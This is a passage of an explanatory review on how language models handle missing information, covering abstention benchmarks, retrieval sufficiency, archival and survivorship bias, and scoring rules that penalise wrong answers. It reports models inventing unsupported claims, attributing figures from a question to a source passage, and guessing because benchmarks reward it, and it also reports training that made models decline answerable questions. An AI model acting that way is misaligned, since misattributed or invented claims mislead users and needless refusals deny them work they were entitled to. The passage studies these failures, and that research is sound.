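Without any change, Qwen detected the gap in about 53 of every 100 incomplete questions and abstained on 21. It therefore answered about 32 despite detecting the gap, and missed the gap in the other 47. The paper focuses on the first kind of failure, but missing the gap was more common for both models.

Judge-Then-Solve raised abstention at detection above 99%, partly because the training rewards only replies that abstain after "UNANSWERABLE". The rise in noticing is more impressive for DeepSeek than for Qwen, which noticed just as often with a prompt alone and gained only 6.6 points of abstention from training. Both models also became too cautious. DeepSeek declined 7.6% of the answerable questions and Qwen 5.3%, though neither had declined any before.

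A large improvement from one prompt suggests that a model could already detect many of the gaps but did not act on them by default. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) supports this by reporting that one training example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains. Restoring the example's single missing sentence removed the improvement, so the example has to contain a gap. Even a request to answer "a general question", with no question attached, worked as the example. A model is unlikely to learn to detect missing conditions from a single example, so the training probably changed how it used an ability it already had.

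### An invented price

Madiraju's experiments show how easily a model can stop treating missing information as a reason not to answer. The model declined to give Jones's total when asked "Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?" But when the question instead began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42 without comment. The original problem mentioned neither the birthplace nor the price.

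Madiraju repeated this comparison with 150 word problems and four models. Each problem had one version with a useless invented fact and one with an invented number that the model could use. The table shows the results when the invented fact was about someone in the problem.

| Model | Said it was unanswerable: useless fact | Said it was unanswerable: usable number | Gave an answer: useless fact | Gave an answer: usable number |
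|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |

A model can object that a problem lacks information and then answer it, so the two kinds of reply overlap. When Madiraju also included invented facts about people who weren't in the problem, the usable number lowered the rate of objections by 8 to 30 percentage points and raised the rate of answers by 9 to 37 points. In each model family, objections fell less for the larger model, but the rise in answers did not vary consistently with size.

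The models may not have done anything wrong. Someone who says "given that Jones sells each of them for $3" seems to be asking for a calculation using that price, and Madiraju accepts that $42 is a legitimate answer. No instruction limited the models to facts from the original problem. The best reply would probably be "$42, if the price is $3", with a note that the problem doesn't give a price.

The behaviour is riskier when the number comes from somewhere other than the user, such as a bad search result or another model. Some replies also went beyond accepting a supposition and attributed it to the source. When asked about an encyclopaedia passage on the Normans, models sometimes wrote that "the passage states" a figure that appeared only in the question, so a reader would think the source supported it.

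Madiraju also prompted Gemma-4-E2B to label each question as one to answer, ask about or reject before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and it correctly rejected fewer self-contradictory questions. This was one prompt on a very small model, but it suggests that the explicit check in Judge-Then-Solve may work less well when a model is only told to do it and not trained to.

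### Documents that cover part of a question

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds documents and adds them to the prompt for the model to answer from. Google Research's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* argues that developers have focused too much on whether the retrieved text is relevant and should instead ask whether it is sufficient to answer the question. For example, a university's page about tuition fees is relevant to the cost of a degree, but it isn't sufficient if the student also needs to know the rent.

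Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Sufficient Context*, had a model label whether each context contained enough information to answer the question. They used the labels to separate errors caused by missing text from errors in using the text provided. Models often gave wrong answers even when the context was sufficient, and often gave right ones when it wasn't. Using the label to help decide when to abstain raised accuracy by 2–10% on the questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma models did answer.

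The labels have only two values, so a document that answers two parts of a three-part question counts as insufficient. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, scored each part separately in a small pilot. The pilot used five scenarios, such as a student asking about tuition, living costs and part-time work. Each scenario came with six versions of the reference material, which covered one, two or all three parts of the question.

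Some versions could easily lead a model to a wrong inference. In a question about healthcare for people with UK visas, the material included the facts that the applicant must pay a surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement as the applicant, but not what the surcharge covered. A model might conclude that healthcare was free for the whole family.

When the prompt only introduced the reference material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim about 71% of the parts of questions that the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Mohammadi then added an instruction to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover part of the question, and the rates fell to 0% and 6%. Llama became slightly too cautious, withholding 7% of the answers that the material contained, up from 1%.

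In the first pair of figures, a claim counted as unsupported if it was missing from the material, even if it was true and the model had learned it in training. The figures therefore don't measure how often the models were wrong. A student who asks about living costs might welcome a reasonable figure from the model's general knowledge, but it may be out of date, and the student can't tell which sentences came from the university.

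The second pair shows that both models could usually tell which parts the material covered. What they did by default depended on what the prompt asked for. Liu and colleagues also explicitly told their models to admit gaps, but most of them still failed on more than half of the problems. An instruction helps only with gaps that the model can detect, and the difference is probably that some tasks make gaps harder to detect. A model can find that a short text doesn't mention part-time work just by searching it, but it may need several steps of a calculation to discover that a problem lacks a condition.

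Some unsupported claims remained even with the instruction, mostly because the models made the material sound more definite than it was. "Most programmes require 6.5" became a required score of 6.5, and "many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "No". These changes are hard to count. As judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged additions of this kind in 2% of its own answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged them in 17% and 19% of the same answers. Even Sonnet, the stricter judge, flagged unsupported claims about only 2% and 9% of the uncovered parts, so the main result holds with either judge.

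The pilot has only 30 cases and two models. Mohammadi wrote the cases and was the only person to check the judge's verdicts. Each model answered every case five times, which made the rates more stable but did not add new situations. Haiku's almost perfect score with the instruction may also mean the cases were too easy to reveal its limits.

### Naming what is missing

If a model must decide whether a document is sufficient, it may do better by first saying what the document lacks. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, built a method on this idea. It works in three steps:

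1. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, states five times what information is missing.
2. A program compares the five statements by meaning and picks the one most similar to the rest.
3. GPT-4o searches the document for the supposedly missing information. If it finds it, the document counts as sufficient, and if not, as insufficient.

The model judges sufficiency repeatedly because single judgments are unstable. One passage said that Metallica's earnings rose to $43.1 million in 2004 thanks to their tour, and the question was how much they earned from the tour. The model judged the passage sufficient in one run and insufficient in another. The final search helps keep the model from imagining gaps and, like the checklist for clinical notes, gives it something specific to look for.

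The table compares the method's accuracy with that of GPT-4o when asked directly whether the document was sufficient.

| Dataset | GPT-4o asked directly | Name the gap, then search |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| MuSiQue, with unanswerable questions | 59.5% | 72.1% |
| BBC news questions | 63.9% | 78.8% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 82.9% | 69.5% |
| FaithEval | 78.1% | 57.6% |

The method helped most when the answer required several steps or some inference. It did much worse on SQuAD 2.0 and FaithEval, where the search accepted text that only implied an answer. In one FaithEval example, a sentence saying that teachers are at high risk of burnout had been deleted from the passage. The passage still listed stress as a hazard of the job, so the method judged it sufficient to answer a question about what teachers are at high risk of. The official label was "insufficient", but many readers would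 agree with the method.

Jain and Garimella then told GPT-4o to reject inferences and accept only explicit statements. Accuracy rose to 84.1% on SQuAD 2.0 and 90.2% on FaithEval. The FaithEval figure is less impressive because every passage in the part they used lacks the answer. A stricter standard leads the model to label more passages insufficient, and on this test that label is always correct. The result does show that whether a passage is sufficient depends on how much inference a user will accept. A developer has to decide that before a model's answers can be judged right or wrong.

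### Definitions in another part of the document

All of these methods assume that a careful reader of the text could notice the gap, but sometimes the text looks complete. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, describe a distribution agreement in which a distributor must report any unauthorised use of the "Trademarks". A clause elsewhere defines these as only the names in Exhibit A. When asked whether the distributor has to report someone who uses a similar name that isn't in the exhibit, GPT-5.6-terra gave the wrong answer if it saw only the reporting clause, and the right one if it also saw the definition.

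A chatbot that retrieves passages from a contract can easily miss such a definition. In Wu and Xiao's retrieval tests, only 29–44% of the retrieved sets included the relevant passage.

To measure the effect, researchers wrote documents for an imaginary trading desk and an imaginary restaurant group, each with its own vocabulary. Some terms were common words with a new meaning, some were invented, and some were words used in their ordinary sense. The models answered multiple-choice questions about the terms without seeing the definitions.

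| Type of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash: errors | GPT-6-astra: errors |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Word in its ordinary sense | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Models made fewer errors with an unfamiliar word than with a familiar word that had an unfamiliar meaning. The interpolation hypothesis predicts this, since a model can easily fill the gap with a common word's ordinary meaning. The result also fits the earlier finding that a familiar name can make a model less likely to decline to answer.

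The models' confidence gave little warning of these errors. When DeepSeek answered each question ten more times, it repeated 93 of its 229 original errors in all ten answers. For common words with a new meaning, disagreement among the ten answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.56 and the model's stated confidence with an AUROC of 0.46, where guessing would give 0.5. A developer who looked up definitions only when a model seemed unsure would therefore miss many of the cases where the model needed one.

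Asking the model to define the term first didn't help either. DeepSeek's accuracy was 69.9% without a definition, 70.8% when it wrote its own from general knowledge, and 96.6% with the definition from the document.

Adding the definition was a less effective fix for real contracts. On 1,500 questions, with difficult ones deliberately overrepresented, it raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%. It corrected 163 of the original errors and left 157 uncorrected, but it also turned 83 right answers into wrong ones. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract, and in one case the necessary exhibit had been blacked out.

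Models also drafted the answer keys, some of which are unreliable. When one of the researchers checked 27 questions against the sources, 14 were invalid or lacked enough support for the stored answer. Two checking models had disagreed on most of the 27, so the overall share of faulty questions is probably lower. The comparison on the imaginary vocabulary is more trustworthy, because Wu and Xiao chose which terms to redefine before any model wrote the questions.

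A lawyer who saw only the reporting clause might infer from the capital letter in "Trademarks" that the contract defines the term, and ask for the definition. Wu and Xiao's models had to choose one of four answers, so we can't know from the experiment whether they would have asked for it.

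## People and languages the written record left out

A lawyer who has only one clause of a contract can ask for the rest, but a historian can't recover letters that somebody burned two hundred years ago.

Suppose 1,000 people in a county each wrote one letter, and 100 of them were wealthy. Half of the wealthy writers' letters survive, because their families kept them in dry rooms and their descendants gave them to libraries. Only 2% of the other 900 letters survive. This leaves 50 letters from wealthy people and 18 from everyone else, so the wealthy wrote 10% of the original letters but 74% of the surviving ones.

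Survivorship can also mislead people about causes. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) gives the example of a study that looks only at software start-ups still in business. Such a study would probably find that successful firms have expert founders and plenty of venture capital, but many failed firms had these too.

Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that an item is missing depends on what they want to measure. This happens when someone counts wealthy writers from surviving letters, because wealth affects which letters survive. User ratings of chatbots have the same problem, because people tend to leave feedback when something has gone wrong. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a system whose raw feedback implied that 34% of its replies were good, when the corrected figure was 83%.

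### Why more surviving letters don't help

The mix of surviving letters depends on who wrote letters and on how often each group's letters survived:

surviving wealthy / surviving other = (wealthy writers / other writers) × (wealthy survival rate / other survival rate)

In the example, 50/18 = (100/900) × (0.50/0.02), or about 2.8 = 0.11 × 25. Someone who reads the surviving letters learns only the 2.8. Many pairs of values for the other two numbers would also give 2.8, and each pair implies a different share of wealthy writers.

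| How many times likelier a wealthy writer's letter was to survive | Implied share of wealthy writers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 25 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

If the county were ten times as large, there would be 680 surviving letters and 74% would still come from the wealthy. The larger collection would make a reader more certain of the wrong figure. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) shows this with chatbot replies that users had accepted or rejected. When the sample included rejected replies at about twice the rate of accepted ones, the bias remained no matter how large the sample grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

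Outside evidence can help correct a skewed record. Suppose 80% of wealthy writers and 30% of poorer writers supported a new railway, so 35% of all writers did, but support among the surviving letters is 67%. If a tax roll shows that 10% of the writers were wealthy, a historian can weight the two groups accordingly and recover the 35% figure. This works only if the 18 surviving letters from poorer writers are typical of that group. If they survived because the writers worked for wealthy families who kept the letters, the opinions in them may be unusual too. Reweighting also can't recover the opinions of a group that left no letters.

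Text usually passes through several filters before a model is trained on it. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) lists unequal chances to write, publish and preserve a text, followed by scanning, text recognition and the selection of training data. The effects multiply. If one group's writing is twice as likely as another's to get through each of five filters, it ends up over-represented by a factor of 32. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) describes the result as a model of p(x | S = 1), the distribution among things that survived. It warns that models learn mainly from text about large companies that are still trading.

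### What people leave unsaid

Even if every letter survived, some facts would be missing because nobody thought them worth writing down, a problem known as reporting bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example from Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in which the phrase "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe" because breathing is too obvious to mention. A model that assumed events happen as often as they are written about would rate murder as more common than breathing. Researchers dealt with this by building large collections of common-sense statements for models to learn from.

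Kamath and colleagues looked for the same bias in models that learn from captioned images. People caption a photo "at the game today!" rather than "a photo of 37 people standing behind a field". In LAION, a collection of about two billion captions, only an estimated 0.1% described where one thing was relative to another and 1.7% gave a count, while the word "black" alone appeared in 3.2%. About 0.1% mentioned something absent, since people rarely caption a picture of a dog and a cat "there are no parrots". Models trained on such captions therefore get relatively few examples of a person noting an absence.

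The open-source models scored an average of 54 percentage points below people on tests of these skills. Larger models, more captions and captions translated from other languages did not close the gap. Better instructions to caption writers did help. Given the same photographs, people mentioned numbers and positions two to three times as often when the instructions asked for more detail, and Kamath and colleagues improved a model by training it on captions of this kind. That remedy depends on still having the photographs, and nobody can now ask nineteenth-century farm labourers about the parts of their daily lives that went unrecorded.

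### Languages and scripts that others describe

A language can have many speakers and still leave little text for a model to learn from. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, compared the everyday strength of 7,613 living languages with their presence in web pages, Wikipedia and other digital collections. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little presence on the platforms that supply most training text, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a disproportionately large presence. About 2,000 languages were above the median for everyday strength but below it for digital presence. Khanna and Li describe these as languages with millions of speakers, but the median cutoff also includes many much smaller ones.

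When a community has published little about itself, a model has to rely on what outsiders wrote. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) tested how this affects what models know about 300 writing systems. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 each answered the same ten yes-or-no questions about every script, such as whether it runs from right to left. Their accuracy ranged from 74.5% to 81.5%.

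On 172 questions, all four models gave the same wrong answer. If their errors had been independent and evenly spread, this would have happened about five times. In 137 of these cases, the models attributed a feature to a script that lacks it, according to Fukui's database, and 75 of those were about religious use. Fukui's explanation is that most text about lesser-known scripts comes from missionaries, scholars and travel guides, so the models fall back on a stereotype of non-Western scripts as ancient, pictorial and sacred, which would be a form of interpolation.

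Some of the supposed errors are doubtful. The database doesn't class Thaana, the script of the Maldives, as religious because officials developed it for administration, but a script can serve both purposes. The database also marks "right to left" as wrong for Egyptian demotic, which scribes normally wrote in that direction. Without the questions about religion, 97 shared errors remain, and in 62 of them the models added a feature. Fukui compares this with an even split, which is fair only if "yes" and "no" were the right answer equally often.

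The agreement between models is more robust. Even with religion excluded, the models tended to wrongly add the same features, with an average correlation of 0.87. The most likely reason is that their training text overlaps, since four competing companies built them. However, the models had to answer "yes" or "no", so the study can't show whether they would have admitted that they didn't know.

### Models trained on old books

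Some researchers train models only on historical text to study a period without hindsight. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM from 54 billion tokens of English written between 1700 and 1913. Books from Harvard Library's collections supply 97.68% of the text. Another 0.07% comes from the Proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, which record the words of many ordinary witnesses and defendants. The sources are mostly American and British and include no newspaper collection.

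Luo and colleagues worked hard to keep out text written after 1913, but later issues of some long-running journals got in because the library had dated those journals by their first issue. The model had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the dates of these events made the failures easy to find. There is no equally simple check for a missing group of people, because checking the model's answers about them requires another source.

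The test of TypewriterLM's historical knowledge also favoured well-known events. Luo and colleagues took events from Wikipedia timelines and kept only those that a current Gemini model could identify and date. TypewriterLM still gave a fully correct answer for at most 6.2% of the events before its cutoff.

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, test whether a model can write as a particular kind of person would have written between 1831 and 1930. Their 866 questions draw on 187 texts. They began with a random selection of library books and rejected famous authors. They then searched for neglected perspectives, adding women's writing, the life story of a formerly enslaved man, and works in English from publishers in cities such as Bombay and Tokyo.

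GPT-5.6 scored highest at writing a passage to fit a given context, with 71.7 on a scale where genuine period passages average 90. The conversational version of Talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, scored 32.9. Giving GPT-5.4 a wrong description of the writer lowered its score from 68.0 to 54.3. The stronger models still tended to caricature the period, making characters in novels say "thee" and "thou" where they shouldn't have and portraying women as exaggeratedly pious.

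Underwood and colleagues state that published writing disproportionately reflects "elite experience," so a perfect score would not mean that a model could represent everyone alive at the time. They add that a model of people drawn at random from the streets of 1850 would need a very different test. *Time Machine Experiments* similarly advises treating such a model as an extension of what people wrote and preserved, not as evidence of what "people in 1930" believed.

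### Filling in missing lives

Historians call the omission of people from the record archival silence. A historian can simply state that the evidence is missing, but writing only about people with good records continues the omission. In 2008 the scholar Saidiya Hartman proposed critical fabulation, which describes lives that the archives of slavery left out through storytelling that is openly speculative but stays within the limits of the surviving evidence.

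Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Confabulation*, tested whether language models could help fill gaps in the records of little-known people. They built timelines of these people's lives from the Black Writing and Thought Collection, which holds 20,686 documents from the early 1700s onwards. They then removed one event from a timeline and asked a model to supply it, given the other events and the missing event's date range. For example, a timeline might record that a woman took a teaching post in 1871 and testified at a trial in 1880, with a blank between them.

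The test requires answers that the models did not see in training. The abstract calls the texts unpublished, but much of the collection had already appeared in print. Sui and colleagues therefore concentrated on OLMo-2, a family of models whose training text is public, and searched that text for every sentence in the collection. They discarded any document with at least 100 matches, which left 16,187 documents. They then looked for names that appeared in at least three of these documents but fewer than 100 times in the training text. After removing people mentioned only in passing, they had 156 people, with a median of six events each.

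Another model, OpenAI's o3, wrote the timelines from the documents. Three specialists in African American studies checked 30 timelines and found 98.3% of the events correct, but only two-thirds of the timelines included the person's most significant events.

An answer counted as correct if a program that compares storylines rated it similar enough to the real event. The researchers set the cutoff using one history student's judgements. A correct answer therefore describes a similar kind of event, but might name the wrong town or employer. The table shows the share of correct answers with the basic prompt, with the type of event added as a hint, and with the best combination of prompt and hint.

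| Model | Basic prompt | With hint | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 51.0% | 55.5% | 59.7% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 44.9% | 48.4% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.6% | 46.5% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.6% | 45.4% | 49.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8% | 38.5% | 58.8% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 24.7% | 29.2% | 33.0% |

The last column overstates the models' performance because it uses the best prompt for each model, chosen after the results were known. Without the hint, OLMo-2-7B's score ranged from 20.2% to 49.1% depending on the prompt. OLMo-2 models did about as well as comparable models with secret training data, so memorised text probably doesn't explain most of the results. Memorised text could still have helped GPT-5-chat, since nobody outside OpenAI can search its training text.

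Models did best on events about a person's role or position, with 44.8% correct, and worst on changes in what the person thought, with 24.9%. The interpolation hypothesis would predict this gap, because careers often follow a familiar pattern, whereas opinions are harder to guess from the surrounding events. The gap also limits what the method can recover for historians, who may be most interested in what was unusual about a person's life. The main results don't include a simple baseline, such as always guessing a typical event for someone of that period, so it is unclear how much the models used the details of each particular life.

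The test also marks where the gap is, much as a placeholder does in AbsenceBench. Sui and colleagues left the harder problem of finding unmarked gaps to later work. Everyone in the test appears in at least three documents, so it can't measure how well a model would reconstruct the life of someone who appears in none.

### Should models invent the missing parts?

The case for reconstruction is strongest when the invented details are clearly labelled. Sui and colleagues want a model to offer several possibilities that fit the evidence, rather than confidently fill the gap with a single version presented as the truth. Reconstruction could also lead to real evidence. If a model suggests that a woman spent the 1870s teaching at a church school, a historian can look for the school's records, which perhaps nobody had thought to check.

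The main risk is that the label gets lost, so a reader who meets an invented event in a quotation or a search result can't tell that a model made it up. Even the best model in the test was wrong about four events in ten, judged by a fairly loose standard. Chatbots easily repeat a fiction once it is online, as they did with the invented disease bixonimania. A little-documented person is especially vulnerable, because there may be few genuine records to contradict the invention. If three documents mention someone, one invented biography could easily be longer than all three together.

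Beyene and Dancy (2026), in *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics*, warn that models asked only to transcribe old documents can also create plausible but false historical records. They cite a study in which GPT-4o read Russian manuscripts from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In 59% of its errors, it inserted letters that looked suitably old but didn't belong in the text.

Later models may then train on false or uniform text. Vanmassenhove (2025), in *Losing our Tail, Again*, argues that rare forms disappear when models train repeatedly on the output of other models. In one translation experiment, the French word "présidentes" (female presidents) disappeared completely. The same process could remove unusual details from life stories, although the experiment didn't test this.

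For some neglected people who now seem to have left no evidence, accurate transcription of surviving documents would supply it, so it makes sense to try that before resorting to invention. Howard University's Black Press Archives hold more than 2,000 newspaper titles on microfilm, and much of the material was still not digitised in late 2025. Beyene and Dancy reviewed research on text-recognition systems and found that Black newspapers seldom appear in the tests or the reported training data. A developer can therefore report excellent accuracy without learning that a system scrambles a newspaper's columns.

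### Tests that include only the survivors

A test for bias can be affected by the same selection that shaped the record it examines. In *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts*, Singh, Bhatia and Joshi (2026) tested whether CLIP, a model that matches images to text, rates art by women lower than art by men. They measured how closely images of 1,500 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York matched descriptions such as "masterpiece". They found no significant difference between 534 works by men and 209 by women.

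Singh and colleagues left 618 objects, or 41.2% of those they had gathered, out of the comparison because they couldn't assign the maker a gender. Some had no named maker, and others had a name that the software couldn't classify as male or female. They point out that European guilds often excluded women, whose work museums then catalogued as anonymous or under a male relative's name. The audit therefore compares women who got past these barriers with men who mostly didn't face them, and it can't show how the model treats the work of women whose names are lost.

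The paper reports that most of the excluded objects were textiles, ceramics and woodwork, which would fit this history. But its figures conflict, because it counts 431 such objects among those excluded but puts only 115 of all 1,500 objects in the category that covers decorative arts and textiles. The measure was also crude, since the artist's gender, the medium, the date and the shape of the work together explained less than 2% of the variation in scores. Singh and colleagues accept that their result doesn't prove the model is fair.

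### Repeating a skewed record without saying so

If 74% of surviving letters came from wealthy writers, a model can report that figure accurately, but would be wrong to infer that 74% of all letter writers were wealthy. The model can't work out the true figure from the letters, but it can warn that poorer people's letters were less likely to survive. That warning doesn't require the survival rates, only the general knowledge that they probably differed.

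Fukui examines whether models repeat a skewed account, and Sui and colleagues examine whether models can fill gaps in one. Nobody appears to have directly tested whether models warn readers about the skew without being asked. Chronologic comes close with 62 questions that a model should decline, but these ask for information nobody had at the time. They don't test whether a model points out that the surviving books represent some people much better than others.

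Science has a similar problem in publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish positive results and leave null results, which find no effect, in a drawer. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, defines a "null result gap" for a body of literature:

Δ = share of hypotheses presented as successful − share that are true

In psychology, about 92% of published hypotheses appear successful, but only about 36% of the findings in a sample of 100 studies held up when other researchers repeated the studies. The gap of 56 percentage points is a rough estimate, because a failed repeat doesn't prove that the original finding was false, and the two percentages come from different sets of studies.

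Chauhan then argues that AI systems for research could make the problem worse at each stage. A search finds mostly positive papers, a model turns them into a confident summary, and an automated reviewer rewards the confidence. Chauhan estimates the total amplification at 2.18 by multiplying factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which are guesses based on related research, not measurements of a working system. In psychology, this would raise the gap from 0.56 to 1.22. A difference between two shares can't exceed 1, so Chauhan treats the result only as an index.

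No study seems to have directly tested whether models allow for unpublished null results, for example by lowering their confidence in an effect that only published studies support. The closest evidence is about related failures. Chauhan cites a 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee in which models' summaries of research made broader claims than the originals in 26–73% of cases. In Min and colleagues' tests, small models rarely treated the name "highlights digest" as a sign that titles might be missing. Neither result shows what a strong model would do if asked how much to trust a set of published trials.

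An unpublished study sometimes leaves a trace, unlike a lost letter. Franco and colleagues (2014) started from one programme's list of social-science experiments, so they knew which had never been published. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones. Medical trial registries also make unpublished studies traceable, and a model with web access could check how many registered trials never reported a result. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that researchers now have more reason to publish their failures, because models can search through far more of them than a person would read.

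## How to test for confident gap-filling

A test can encourage the behaviour it is meant to detect. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, so a model with a chance p of being right scores p points on average by answering and none by abstaining. Guessing therefore scores better than abstaining even when p is tiny, as with Kalai's birthday. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess scores a quarter of a point on average.

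Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Model A signals uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates. Model B is the same, except that it guesses whenever A would abstain. Some of its guesses are right, so B gets the higher score.

Two OpenAI models show a similar pattern on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues give these results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
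|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, has slightly higher accuracy but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Deducting just 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse their ranking.

### Choosing the penalty

Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model with a probability p of being right can expect this score from answering:

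p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The denominator is positive, so the expected score is above zero only if p is greater than t. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by answering when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold and abstaining otherwise.

At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. If a model has an 80% chance of being right, answering earns 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 points on average, so it should answer. At 70%, the average is 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20 points, so it should abstain. The paper by Kalai and colleagues gives the penalty as 2, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at two-thirds. A threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9, and a threshold of 0 gives the usual scoring with no penalty.

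Other papers use versions of the same rule. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of retrieval systems, deducts 4 points per error, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p, the chance of being right, is above 80%. *I-CALM* (2026) includes a scheme that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Under that scheme, answering has the higher expected score when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, which means p is above 70%.

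*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that such a rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model estimates its chance of being right accurately. For example, a model that puts its chance at 90% when it is actually 60% would answer at t = 0.75 and lose 0.6 points per question on average.

Evaluators also disagree about whether to tell the model the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues would state the threshold in the prompt, as some national exams with penalties do in their instructions. They argue that no single model is best without a stated threshold, because larger penalties favour cautious models over bold ones. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* doesn't tell the systems about the penalty, because it aims to measure how the products behave as sold.

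The unannounced penalty measures a model's default caution, which is what most users get, while the announced penalty measures whether the model can adjust its caution when the stakes change. A tester can check for this adjustment by repeating the questions at several thresholds. At t = 0.9, more than 90% of the answers the model still gives should be right.

### Whether evaluators have changed their scoring

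Kalai and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user, which might include "I don't know", should get 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations should get 5 or 6.

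The review covered only the best-known leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues note that some less prominent tests accept "I don't know", and that Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration alongside accuracy. They argue that a few such measures can't outweigh the main scores, so the main scores need to change.

Little has changed since then. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found that none of four current benchmarks rewarded abstention. In HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, models give a confidence score with each answer. But when the testing company Artificial Analysis runs it, the headline score is still the share of right answers, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

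How much this matters depends on how developers use the benchmark. If they use its questions and scoring in training, the model directly learns to guess. Tong and colleagues' experiment supports this, since rewarding only correct answers in training made Qwen3-8B worse at handling incomplete problems. If developers only use the benchmark to compare finished models, the effect is indirect and harder to measure. They may prefer the version that guesses more because it scores higher.

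### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a widely reported test that Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, does penalise errors. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Models answer without web search, and the prompt says that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

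If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies in these four groups, the three main measures are

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score was originally called the Omniscience Index. It deducts one point per error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. The hallucination rate excludes the questions a model got right and measures how often the model answered the rest incorrectly.

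Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero at launch. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth. The table gives some of the launch results from the paper and from the announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The share of wrong answers and the last two net scores are calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Net score |
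|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |

The top model depends on the measure. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, and Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score. Haiku abstained often, but its accuracy was so low that it still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

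In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, with 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong, so the scores are not comparable with those from the first version. Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, on the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so the model answered 12% of the questions wrongly. Dividing this by the 21% of questions it didn't get right gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be between 51% and 63%.

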